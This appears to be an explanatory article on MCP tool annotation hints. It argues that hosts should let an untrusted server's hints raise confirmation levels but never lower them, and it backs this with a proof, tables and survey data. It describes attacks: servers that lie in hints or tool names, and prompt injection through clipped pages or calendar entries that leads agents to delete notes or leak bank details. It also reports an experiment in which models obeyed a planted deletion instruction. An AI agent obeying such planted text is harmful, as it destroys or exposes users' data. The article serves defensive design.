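# Agent tool hints: why an untrusted server may add caution but not waive it

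## Tools, servers, hosts and the four hints

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts mostly through tools, which are functions that the model can ask other software to run, such as a web search or a database query. Many agents get their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. The project behind MCP counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it released the current revision in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

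Someone who keeps years of notes in an online notebook asks an agent to tidy up the old ones. The model reads a few and selects forty to delete. It then requests a call to `delete_note`, a tool provided by the notebook company, on a note titled "Lease 2021". The application can run the call immediately or first show the user the note's title and wait for approval. Requiring approval every time means forty confirmation boxes, and the user may well stop reading them around the tenth. If the application never requires approval and the model was wrong about the lease, the user loses that note. To choose sensibly, the application needs information about what `delete_note` does, and the handiest description comes from the people who wrote the tool.

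The application is the host. It gives the model the conversation and the list of tools, and receives the model's requests to use them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it also controls which connections exist, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. The notebook company's program is the server, which offers the tools, describes them and carries out requests to use them. It may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. Protocol documents often use "client" to mean the host. Strictly, a client is the connector that the host opens to one server, and a host may have many open at once.

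The model picks the tool, and can do so without the user specifying one. But its choice is only a request to the host, which may or may not forward it to the server. The host is the natural place for a person to stop the call, because the server can act on the request once it receives it.

The server and the host each have only part of the information. By design, a server doesn't get the full conversation and can't look into other servers. The notebook company's server therefore receives a request to delete a certain note, but not the user's request for tidying or the instruction, two messages earlier, to keep anything about the flat. The server gives the host a description of the tool beforehand and a result afterwards. When the server runs on someone else's machine, the host can't observe what the code did in between.

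### The four hints

Before any call, the host sends each server a `tools/list` request. For each tool the reply holds a name, usually a description in ordinary language, a schema for the arguments, and, if the server's author chose to add it, a field with the name `annotations`. The notebook's delete tool might appear in that reply like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "title": "Delete note",
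  "description": "Permanently delete one note from the notebook",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "note_id": { "type": "string", "description": "ID of the note" }
    },
    "required": ["note_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The tool is invented, but it follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Its four values are the ones that Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for building MCP servers, gives as its model for a delete tool. They mean that the tool changes something, that the change may destroy data, that deleting the same note twice has the same effect as deleting it once, and that the tool touches nothing outside the notebook.

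In MCP, these fields are called tool annotations. Each is a hint, a yes/no statement by the server about its own tool, with a default value that applies when the server leaves it out.

| Hint | The question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | false |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool modifies things, may it destroy as well as add? | true |
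| `idempotentHint` | If the host repeats a call with the same arguments, does the repeat change nothing further? | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with an open-ended world of outside entities? | true |

The questions about destruction and repetition only make sense for a tool that is not read-only. The protocol's schema (the formal definition of its messages) illustrates the last hint with a web search tool, which works in an open world, and a memory tool, which works in a closed one. The boundary depends on what counts as "external". As the Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges, the word can mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network, so two careful tool authors could label the same tool differently.

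The defaults are pessimistic. A tool without any hints is treated as one that modifies its environment, may do so destructively, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with outside systems. Hosts use the hints mainly to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. In the blog's examples, a host might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool from a trusted server, but show one for a destructive tool and list the files it would delete.

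A hint describes a tool, but the host has to decide about individual calls. The `tools/call` message that starts a call carries the tool's name and arguments, and the hints stay as they were when the server listed the tool. `delete_note` has the same four hint values whether the note is an empty scratchpad or the only copy of a lease. The problem is worse for broad tools such as `execute_sql`, one of the specification's sample definitions, which takes a database query as free text. The query might read three rows or drop a table, and a single `destructiveHint` has to cover both. An honest author will set it to true, since the hint indicates whether the tool *may* be destructive, and a host that acts on it will then ask about many harmless reads.

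The hints entered the protocol in the revision of March 26, 2025 (MCP revisions are named by date) and have hardly changed since. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the official Python SDK's generated types for the current revision, has the same four fields with the same defaults. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists the differences from the November 2025 revision, has no entry about the hints, though it includes changes as drastic as the removal of sessions.

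### What the protocol asks of the host

Two of the protocol's requirements are relevant to the notebook case. The first, from the Model Context Protocol page on tools, is that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The second is that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and that applications SHOULD show the user confirmation prompts. Both appear in the same words in the previous revision of the page.

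MCP follows the conventions of internet standards, where MUST in capitals marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. So distrust of hints is compulsory, while keeping a human in the loop is strongly recommended. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the previous revision, sounds stricter when it says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But that "must" is in lower case, and under the document's own conventions the key words have their special force only in capitals. The overview also says that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. If a host deletes the lease without asking, its message is still well-formed, and the server cannot check whether anybody approved it.

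The requirement to treat hints as untrusted does not specify what that means. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, it was a compromise after a dispute over whether untrusted hints are of any use at all, and it lets each host decide how much weight to give a hint based on what the host knows about the server. The comment on the hints in the Model Context Protocol schema types is stricter. It tells clients "never" to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Taken literally, this means ignoring hints that a tool is dangerous as well as hints that it is safe.

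Hosts are still under some pressure to use the hints. According to the security advice on the Model Context Protocol page, clients should ask the user to confirm "sensitive operations" and should show the tool's inputs before calling the server. To follow the first recommendation, a host has to know which operations are sensitive. It could keep its own list of tools, judge from names and descriptions, or ask about every operation. Only the hints give it a ready-made classification, provided the server has filled them in.

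A server can also ask the user a question through a feature called elicitation, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes. The server returns a request for input instead of a result. The host shows the question and identifies the server that sent it, and the user accepts, declines or cancels. The host can then resend the original call with the answer. In the Model Context Protocol announcement of the current revision, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, mentions a query that would delete data as one use for elicitation. But elicitation can't replace the host's own approval step, because the question comes up only after the call has reached the server, and only if the server's author chose to ask it.

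### Three ways a call goes wrong

The notebook example can go wrong in at least three ways, and whether a hint can help depends on what has gone wrong.

A server's author may lie about what a tool does. For example, a tool named `summarize_notes` could delete each note after reading it, even though its author has set `readOnlyHint: true`. Nothing in the protocol prevents this, and the Model Context Protocol blog warns about such a case. A host that skips its confirmation box because of that value lets the attacker turn off a security check. A host that ignores the value is no worse off than if the field were empty, but it still isn't safe. The attacker also wrote the title and description shown in the box, and a user who reads "Summarize notes" will probably click yes. Hints don't help here, because an attacker who wants to delete the notes benefits only from hints that falsely mark the tool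 as safe.

An author may also be honest but careless. The MCP project maintains a demonstration server, "Everything", for developers to learn from. Until May 2026 only one of its 18 tools carried hints, according to olaservo (2026), the contributor who added the rest, in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. The hint fields had existed for more than a year by then. Missing hints are less serious than wrong ones, because cautious defaults apply, provided that the host honours them. If the author writes the `read_note` tool first and copies its hints into `delete_note`, the host receives the same `readOnlyHint: true` that a liar would have sent, with nothing to indicate the motive. A defence that works against the liar's hint will therefore work against this one, but a host that wants to excuse honest mistakes while catching dishonest ones will need information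 about the author from elsewhere. Careless authors can also make a tool look more dangerous than it is, for example by leaving `destructiveHint: true` on a tool that only appends a line, which normally leads to a needless question.

In the remaining case, the tool works as described and its hints are accurate, but the call is still bad because the model made it for a bad reason. The model may have taken "old" to mean notes created long ago when the user meant notes that nobody had opened in years. Or it may have followed planted instructions. Language models act on instructions in the material they read, and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. If the user once clipped a web page into the notebook, and the page told any AI assistant to delete everything tagged "bank", the model might do so. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack using the description of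 a malicious calendar event. The agent read it through an MCP calendar server and also had a tool for running code on the user's machine.

A hint doesn't make the model more resistant to any of this, and the server can't catch the error either, because it has so little information about the conversation. But `destructiveHint: true` can lead the host to stop and ask for confirmation, and then the user, who knows about the lease, sees its title in the box and says no. The hint marks the kind of call where a mistake can do serious harm, without indicating whether the model has made one. That is enough here if the user reads the box and the host would not have asked anyway.

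Even an accurate `readOnlyHint: true` doesn't rule out a leak in the same situation, because it means only that the tool modifies nothing, and secrets can leave without anything being modified. A web search tool can be truthfully read-only, but a model under the influence of planted text can still put the user's bank details into the search query, which sends them to whoever runs the search. The blog makes the related point that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, since the risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

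The value of a hint from an unknown server depends heavily on whether it signals danger or safety. A warning can help when its author is honest and the model is wrong, and heeding a mistaken one usually takes only an extra click. A reassurance helps only if it is true, and the host can't tell a true one from a lie or a careless copy. Under the asymmetric rule, when a host has no independent reason to believe a server, that server's hints may therefore make the host more cautious about a call, but never less.

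## The rule: a hint may raise caution but not lower it

"More cautious" needs an exact meaning before anyone can check whether a host follows the asymmetric rule. A host has only a few ways to treat a tool call, and they fall into an order:

- Level 0: run the call without asking.
- Level 1: ask once per session. The user's first approval of a tool covers later calls to it until the session ends.
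- Level 2: ask at every call.
- Level 3: refuse the call.

At level 0, a call can reach the server without approval. Level 1 requires an approval at some point in the session, level 2 requires a separate approval for each call, and level 3 blocks every call, even with approval. If the user gives the same answers throughout, any call that gets through at one level also gets through at every lower level, so moving up the scale may block more calls but won't let additional ones through. The scale doesn't measure usefulness. For example, a host that refuses every call keeps all the notes safe but can't tidy any of them.

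All four levels exist in practice. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 open-source hosts and agent SDKs (developer kits for building hosts) handle an ordinary MCP call by default. Thirty-two run it with no approval step, which is level 0, and seven prompt first, which is roughly level 2. The source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an example of level 1, a function for remembering an approval within a session, in the file that *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)* modifies. Level 3 can also come from outside the host. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how an administrator can write a deny policy that stops MCP tools from changing production resources.

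### The maximum and what it guarantees

Let *b* be the baseline, the level that the host applies when the server has said nothing. Let *s* be the level that the server's hints suggest. The server never sends a level. It sends hints, and the host translates them with a table of its own, in which "read-only" might stand for 0 and "destructive" for 2. If the server sends no hints, there is no *s* and the host applies *b*. (MCP's pessimistic defaults tell the host to treat a silent server's tool as destructive. In these terms, a host that does so has chosen a high *b*.)

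For an untrusted server, the host applies max(*b*, *s*), the higher of the two levels. For a trusted server, it may apply *s*, even when *s* is lower than *b*.

The guarantee has a three-line proof. In it, *h* is whatever the server declares and *s*(*h*) is the level the host's table assigns to it.

1. The maximum of two numbers is never smaller than either of them, so max(*b*, *s*(*h*)) ≥ *b* for every *h*.
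2. A server that declares nothing gets exactly *b*.
3. So no declaration gets a server's calls less caution than silence would.

Even a malicious author who knows the host's table and chooses *h* accordingly cannot get less caution than by leaving the fields empty. This holds however many servers lie, and even if the table is bad. If the host's developers mistakenly assigned 0 to "destructive", the host would miss warnings, but its caution would never fall below *b*.

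The guarantee alone is not a reason to prefer the maximum over simpler rules, because a host that ignores every hint and always applies *b* also satisfies it. The advantage of the maximum is that it uses warnings. It is never less strict than *b*, and it is stricter whenever *s* exceeds *b*. It is also the lowest level that is at least as cautious as both the baseline and the hint, so it adds no more friction than heeding the warning requires. Some of that friction will be unnecessary, because warnings can be false.

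The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s own texts support the rule that an untrusted server's hint may not lower caution. According to the MCP blog, `readOnlyHint` from an untrusted server "isn't actionable". But letting such a hint raise caution conflicts with the MCP schema, which advises against acting on any hint from an untrusted server. The documentation for MCP's C# SDK repeats that advice.

A tool usually carries several hints, and they can disagree. The host then takes the highest of the baseline and all the suggested levels. For example, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool whose hints mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. Before *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)*, Codex's check required approval only if a tool was explicitly marked as not read-only and was also marked as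 destructive or open-world. A call to a tool with `destructiveHint: true` therefore didn't trigger approval if the server also sent `readOnlyHint: true` or left the read-only field empty.

The older check had some basis in the protocol, where whether a tool is destructive only matters if the tool is not read-only. But a server that sends both values has made at least one mistake. The host can't tell which value is wrong, so asking a needless question is the safer error.

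### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is only that the host's response never falls below *b*. If *b* is 0, any behaviour satisfies the guarantee, including that of a host with no safeguards.

A high baseline doesn't ensure that anyone reads the prompt. Yao and colleagues say they count whether a blocking human decision exists, "not whether users read it". Once the user approves a call, the rule offers no further protection, and the mislabeled `summarize_notes` tool is just as destructive as it would be without the prompt.

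The rule also doesn't stop a server from withdrawing an earlier warning. The Model Context Protocol allows the set of tools that a server offers to change over time. The notebook company could mark `delete_note` as destructive on Monday and publish the tool without hints on Tuesday. The level would drop from max(*b*, *s*) to *b*, which the guarantee permits, and a user who had come to expect a question before each deletion would no longer get one. Similarly, at level 1, an approval from early in the session covers later calls that the server may handle quite differently. A host can reduce this problem by discarding the approval whenever the tool's definition changes.

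Users can lower the level themselves, since the rule restricts only what the server's statements can do. The host must apply a user's explicit permission after taking the maximum. If it instead records "always allow" for `delete_note` by setting *b* to 0 for that tool, the destructive hint raises the level to 2 again at the next call, and the host asks the user again. The host should also store the hints the tool carried when the user gave permission, so that it can ask again if a new warning appears.

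### A baseline that the server cannot influence

The proof treats *b* as fixed while the server varies *h*. If the server can change *b* as well, the proof no longer applies.

Suppose a host sets its baseline *b* by the tool's name, giving 0 to names beginning with "search", "get" or "list" and 2 to all others. It ignores every waiver from an untrusted server and computes the maximum correctly. The malicious author renames `delete_note` to `search_and_tidy`, which lowers *b* to 0. The server sends no warning, so the host runs the deletion without asking, and has in effect accepted a waiver through the name field.

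The same goes for the title, the description and the argument schema, all of which the server's author writes. Only the server's code determines what an argument named `dry_run` does. The server's name for itself is no better a reason to lower caution. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, that name is not guaranteed to be unique, and clients should not rely on it to tell apart tools with the same name from different servers. A host that gave a lower baseline to any server using the notebook company's name would also give it to an impostor.

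Names are weak evidence even when nobody is trying to deceive. For their survey of servers, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that flags a tool as possibly destructive based on verbs in its name, its description, its hints and signs of a confirmation step in its code. They then checked the program against full lists of the tools in 40 repositories. The lists contained 188 destructive tools, of which the program had flagged only 54. The program was meant to draw a sample, not to protect users. Still, a host that used such a program to set its baseline, with 0 for every unflagged tool, would have run the other 134 without asking the user, unless a warning led it to ask.

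A host can still use names and descriptions, but they belong with the hints, as part of *s*. The word "delete" in a tool's name may raise the level above the baseline, but "search" may not lower it.

The baseline has to come from facts that the host, its user or an administrator can establish without relying on the server's word. User settings and company policies qualify, as does the host's knowledge that it has confined a server to a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Yao and colleagues note that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, skips its prompt for sandboxed servers. That baseline is independent of the server, but it can still be too low, because a sandbox on the user's laptop may protect the files there but not a lease stored on the notebook company's computers.

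### A level above the baseline

A warning can change the outcome only if the host has a stricter response than its current one and its table assigns that response to the warning. If a host already asks at every call and its table maps "destructive" to "ask at every call", the result is max(2, 2) and the host's behavior doesn't change.

Yao and colleagues found that a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of their 41 hosts. Seven of those hosts ask for approval anyway, so the hint adds no caution. The other 32 have no approval step and could be more cautious, but they ignore the hint. The two exceptions are Codex CLI, which bases its decision on the hints, and Qwen Code, which leaves the decision to a language model.

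A host with a baseline of 2 could respond to a warning by refusing the call, but that would make an honestly labeled delete tool useless. A better response would fall between asking and refusing, such as making the user type the note's title, requiring approval from a second person, or removing the "always allow" button from the box. The proof requires only an ordered scale, so a host can add any number of intermediate levels. Even showing the warning in the box would give the user some information that an ordinary prompt lacks. According to the Model Context Protocol blog's post on the hints, no known client did this at the time.

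Asking for approval also requires a user who can answer. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused the test calls because no one could approve them. Crush, another coding agent, approves calls automatically in such runs. A request that nobody can answer therefore becomes level 3 in Codex CLI and level 0 in Crush. In a host that behaves like Crush, a warning that raises an unattended call from level 0 to level 2 has no effect, even though the level is calculated correctly.

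### Three tools and three servers

Suppose that the notebook has three tools. `search_notes` only reads, `archive_note` moves a note to an archive from which the user can restore it, and `delete_note` is permanent. The host translates "read-only" as level 0, "modifies but does not destroy" as level 1 and "destructive" as level 2. (The real hints need a more careful reading than this.)

An honest author labels all three tools correctly. A careless author labels `search_notes` correctly but leaves a template's destructive hint on `archive_note` and copies the read-only hint from `search_notes` to `delete_note`.

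Unsuitable defaults can also make a server waive caution by mistake. *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a toolkit from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, sets the read-only hint to true and the destructive hint to false by default, the reverse of MCP's defaults. The read-only default is reasonable for database queries, which the code's comment gives as the reason for it. But if an author kept these defaults for a tool that deletes data, the server would send a waiver that nobody had chosen.

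The lying author wants deletions to run without confirmation, and labels the other two tools accurately to look trustworthy. For `delete_note`, this author can either claim the tool is read-only or send no hint.

The table gives the level the host applies under each of three rules. A believing host applies *s* if there is one and *b* otherwise. An ignoring host always applies *b*.

| Tool | Server | Hint (level suggested) | Asymmetric, *b* = 0 | Believing, *b* = 0 | Ignoring, *b* = 0 | Asymmetric, *b* = 2 | Believing, *b* = 2 | Ignoring, *b* = 2 |
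|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | all three | read-only (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `archive_note` | honest, lying | modifies, does not destroy (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `archive_note` | careless | destructive (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `delete_note` | honest | destructive (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `delete_note` | careless, lying | read-only (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
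| `delete_note` | lying | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At baseline 0, the asymmetric rule gives the same results as believing every hint, because no hint can suggest a level below 0. Compared with ignoring the hints, the rule improves the honest server's row for `delete_note`, where the user now sees the title "Lease 2021" before the note is deleted. The careless server's mistaken warning causes some needless questions about archiving.

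With a baseline of 0, a lying server avoids the approval prompt under all three rules, because the host asks only when the server sends a warning. The server's author doesn't have to make a false statement, since omitting the warning has the same effect as claiming to be read-only. Codex's check worked this way both before and after *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)*. Neither version required approval for a tool whose hint fields were all empty. The Codex CLI that Yao and colleagues examined prompts unless the hints mark the tool as safe, so it does prompt when the hints are empty.

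The rule still helps when servers are honest, and an experiment by Yao and colleagues shows what happens without it. They built a small test server with a `delete_note` tool and had a user ask the agent to list the notes and delete one titled "old draft". The list came back with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. In one version of the server, the destructive hint was the only safeguard. They ran this version 400 times, with five low-cost models and four SDKs that have no approval step by default. The models attempted the planted deletion 180 times and succeeded every time. The hint was accurate, but none of the SDKs acted on it. Under the asymmetric rule, the same hint would have raised the level from 0 to 2, and the user would have seen a request to delete the tax records.

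At baseline 2, the asymmetric rule gives the same results as ignoring every hint. Under both rules, the host asks before running the deletions that the careless and lying servers have marked read-only, whereas a believing host runs them without asking. The two rows for the lying server's `delete_note` illustrate the guarantee. The asymmetric rule gives level 2 whether the server makes the false claim or stays silent, while under the believing rule the false claim lowers the level to 0. The drawback, shown in the first row, is that users have to approve every search, even on the honest server.

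At each of these baselines, a simpler rule would do equally well. The asymmetric rule differs from both alternatives only if the baseline lies strictly between the lowest and highest levels a hint can suggest. With *b* = 1, the honest server's warning still raises deletions to level 2, and the false read-only claim leaves them at 1, whereas a host that believed the claim would lower them to 0. Searching needs one approval per session. But one careless approval of the lying server's tool lets all its later deletions in that session through. If that is too risky, the host can keep *b* at 2 and assign a stricter response to destructive tools, such as making the user type the note's title. This again puts the baseline between the extremes, but every search then needs an approval.

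Under the asymmetric rule, a server author who wants users to see as few prompts as possible does best to send no warnings, whatever the baseline. An honest notebook company that marks its delete tool as destructive may trigger more prompts than a competitor that leaves the field empty. The rule therefore depends on authors who care whether their users lose notes, or who fill in the fields out of diligence. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of the destructive tools on servers in the official MCP registry have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, though the uncertainty is large (a 95% interval of 43% to 88%). Users of those tools depend on the baseline for protection.

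## Which way each hint pushes, and what silence means

The notebook host had only three labels to translate: "read-only", "modifies but does not destroy" and "destructive". A real host receives four yes/no fields, and `true` means more risk in some and less in others. The fields also affect different decisions. Some matter before a call, when the host decides whether to ask the user. Others matter afterwards, when the host may retry a failed call or is about to pass a successful call's output to the model.

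The Model Context Protocol blog gives one example of host behavior for each of the four hints, always for the value `true`. The first two examples concern the confirmation dialog. In the third, the host safely retries an idempotent tool after a failure, and in the fourth, it checks an open-world tool's output for untrusted content. Applying the same logic to `false` gives eight values in total, two per hint. For each hint, the warning is the value that suggests stricter treatment, and the waiver is the other value.

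| Value | Direction | What a host does if it acts on the value | Same as the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | waiver | runs the call without asking | no |
| `readOnlyHint: false` | warning | asks first | yes |
| `destructiveHint: true` | warning (no change if the tool is read-only) | asks first, or asks more insistently | yes |
| `destructiveHint: false` | waiver (no change if the tool is read-only) | asks less often, or not at all | no |
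| `idempotentHint: true` | waiver (no change if the tool is read-only) | repeats a failed call without asking | no |
| `idempotentHint: false` | warning (no change if the tool is read-only) | asks before repeating a failed call | yes |
| `openWorldHint: true` | warning | treats the output as suspect | yes |
| `openWorldHint: false` | waiver | passes the output on without special care | no |

In the Model Context Protocol schema types, the destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only, hence the "no change" entries.

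`destructiveHint: false` is a weaker waiver than `readOnlyHint: true`, because a tool that carries it may still change things, though only by adding to them. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025) gives examples of additive actions from a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on clusters of machines: starting a new program and installing a software package. A user may still want to know about either, so a host that trusts the hint might ask once per session instead of never.

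The idempotent hint matters when the host doesn't know whether a call worked. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice and gets no acknowledgment, so it can't tell whether the payment went through. If the agent sends it again and the tool isn't idempotent, the user pays twice. The caution scale also applies to this decision, with "repeat without asking" at level 0 and "ask before repeating" at level 2. A lying author gains little from a false `idempotentHint: true`, because a malicious server can charge the user twice on the first call. The danger comes mainly from careless authors, and it is small at present, since Nuri found no client that acts on this hint by default.

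A malicious server gains more by falsely declaring `openWorldHint: false`. The Model Context Protocol blog gives an example policy that blocks open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. A malicious search tool that claims to be closed-world would escape the block, and the model could then put the user's bank details into a search query. An untrusted server's `false` also gives the host no reason to trust the tool's output, since the server can return any text and the host has no more reason to believe that text than the hint. Even an honest `false` is a poor guide to whether output is safe. The notebook company correctly labels its tools closed-world, but one of the user's notes contains a clipped web page with instructions for AI assistants.

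### What the defaults leave for a warning to do

In the last column of the table, all four warnings match the defaults and none of the waivers do. A host that applies the defaults therefore treats a tool with empty fields the same as a tool that carries all four warnings. Only a waiver would change what the host assumes, and the host must not rely on a waiver from an untrusted server.

In such a host, as in the notebook example at baseline 2, the asymmetric rule gives the same results as ignoring every hint from an untrusted server. The user therefore loses nothing if the host follows the schema's advice never to act on such hints.

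The defaults also affect what authors have reason to declare. The Model Context Protocol blog advises them to set `readOnlyHint: true` on read-only tools, `destructiveHint: false` on additive ones and `openWorldHint: false` on tools with a closed domain, all of which are waivers. In *Deep Dive*, an article about the vendor product MCPProxy, Dumbris (2026) says the pessimistic defaults were meant to push authors into filling in the fields, but that this hasn't worked. One likely reason is that the defaults only give authors a reason to do so if hosts prompt users about unlabeled tools. If users never see a prompt, adding a waiver can't reduce the number of prompts.

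An explicit warning has an effect if the host distinguishes a declared value from a missing one. According to Nuri, the open-source agent Goose has a mode in which it always asks about a tool with `readOnlyHint: false`, but leaves the decision to the language model if the field is missing.

A warning also matters if the host's baseline is laxer than the defaults. Nuri notes that VS Code asks the user to review an open-world tool's result only if `openWorldHint` is explicitly true. MCPProxy, which sits between agents and servers, sorts tools into "read", "write" and "destructive", and an administrator can choose which of these an agent may use. It puts unlabeled tools under "write" and moves a tool to "destructive" only if `destructiveHint: true` is explicit, although Dumbris describes the sorting as following the protocol's pessimistic defaults. If an agent may use "write" tools but not "destructive"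 ones, MCPProxy will block a `delete_note` tool that is honestly labeled destructive and allow an unlabeled one.

A host can tell a declared hint from an omitted one only if it can receive three states: true, false and unspecified. The official C# developer kit preserves all three, since each hint in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* can be true, false or null. Other kits lose some of this distinction before the server sends the message. Nuri reports that the Go kit always sends `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, so an author who sets no annotation except a display title also declares the tool not read-only, possibly without meaning to.

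*test(github): enforce explicit ReadOnlyHint on every mcp.Tool literal* (jluocsa, 2026) proposes a check for that mistake in GitHub's MCP server, because tools that only read had ended up marked as not read-only and agents had asked for approval of harmless calls. All 97 tool definitions in the server passed. Version 1 of the Python kit has a more dangerous quirk. An author who writes `destructive_hint=True` there, using version 2's spelling, gets no error message, but the kit sends the value under a name that hosts don't recognize, so they see the warning field as empty.

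### How silence becomes a waiver

What the host does with an empty field can depend on a single comparison in its code. Either of these lines might decide whether to ask about a call:

```python
ask = hints.get("destructiveHint") is True
ask = hints.get("destructiveHint") is not False
```

Both lines prompt the user for confirmation when the hint is true and skip the prompt when it is false. They differ only when the field is missing, in which case the first line runs the call without a prompt and the second prompts the user, as the protocol's default requires. A developer who tests the code with a delete tool and an additive tool that both set the hint will not see this difference.

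A host with the first line has a baseline of 0, so its developers have in effect granted every unlabeled tool a waiver in advance. They are still following the asymmetric rule, because their host acts on servers' warnings but never on servers' waivers.

The second line is safer with unlabeled tools, but it isn't enough for an untrusted server either, because the server can turn off the confirmation prompt by sending `false`.

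Yao and colleagues calculated how much the treatment of missing hints matters. If hosts asked about every tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share of host–tool pairs in which a destructive tool runs without enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% in the 25 applications they traced, but users would face many more questions about harmless tools. In the remaining 5.4%, the server had declared the tool safe.

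### When the hints contradict each other

When a tool has both `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: true`, the cautious choice is to heed the destructive warning, as Codex now does. A host that followed the schema literally would ignore that warning because the tool is also marked read-only, which is strange when the host has no reason to believe the server.

OpenAI's developers had written the literal reading into a Codex test, under which a call marked both read-only and destructive needed no approval. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* reversed the expected result and renamed the test `approval_required_when_destructive_even_if_read_only_true`.

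A host should let a warning override a read-only claim only if the server explicitly sent the warning. Many developers set `readOnlyHint: true` and leave the destructive field empty, as the protocol allows. If the host fills in the default, `destructiveHint: true`, before checking for conflicts, it will find one in every such tool. DaleSeo's *Set destructiveHint in tool annotations* describes what looks like a real case. A server offered database-style queries as read-only tools without a destructive hint, and OpenAI's software appeared to apply the default to them anyway. The server's developers then added an explicit `destructiveHint: false` to every query.

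The host can avoid the false conflict by checking the read-only field first and applying the destructive default only to tools that aren't marked read-only. With an untrusted server and a strict baseline, the order makes no difference because the host disregards the read-only hint and asks for approval anyway. With a trusted server, the order determines whether the user has to approve every search.

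Some combinations of hints only look contradictory. `delete_note`, for example, is both destructive and idempotent. Nuri's Kubernetes server sends `idempotentHint: false` with a tool that only lists installed packages, even though repeating a list changes nothing. The value comes from the Go kit and has no meaning for a read-only tool.

### How many tools are silent

Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints that servers send. On July 27, 2026, they took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, the public catalogue of servers, and sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 servers in it that had a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools, and almost all the others failed to connect. For each hint, the researchers recorded an explicit `false` separately from a missing field. They didn't call any of the tools, so they couldn't check whether the servers' declarations were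 true.

Of all the tools, 26.0% had no hints. A single publisher, listed as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, accounts for much of the coverage. It runs 1,274 of the responding servers and offers 44,227 tools, 45.0% of the total, all of which have all four hints. Without this publisher, the share of tools with no hints rises to 47.2%.

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
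| no hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| all four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| a `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| a declared destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Most of the publisher's tools are marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. This combination appears on 39.9% of all tools in the census, but on only 7.3% when the publisher's tools are excluded. The non-destructive and idempotent hints have no meaning for a read-only tool, and "open-world" repeats the default. The remaining hint, `readOnlyHint: true`, is a waiver, so a host that applies the defaults and doesn't trust the server can't use any of the four.

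The figures on destruction barely change when the publisher is removed. Although 65.8% of all tools have a `destructiveHint`, most of these are also marked read-only, which makes the hint inapplicable. The hint applies to 12.9% of all tools, with 3.1% marked destructive and 9.8% marked additive. So among these tools, the waiver is about three times as common as the warning. This could be because tool authors prefer to send waivers, or because most tools that change things only add to them. The census can't distinguish between these explanations, and Trofimov and Novikov make no claims about what tool authors intended.

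These numbers show roughly how much the treatment of an empty field matters. A host that asks only about declared destructive operations would ask about 3.1% of the tools, roughly 3,000. A host that applies the defaults and believes every waiver would ask about between 29% and 37%. The lower figure counts the unlabeled tools and the declared destructive ones, while the higher counts every tool except those that the published figures show to carry a waiver. Most of the tools the second host would ask about have no hints.

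The census covers only remote servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, looked at servers that users run on their own machines. Afsar drew 400 at random from those the registry lists as packages on npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or login details. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints.

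The same measurement on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers gave 41.5%. Well-known servers label their tools more often, so a developer who judges by them will underestimate how often the field is empty. Of the 1,856 tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 had an `annotations` field. The share of silent tools depends on which servers one counts, but outside the largest publisher's servers it is around half or more in every broad sample.

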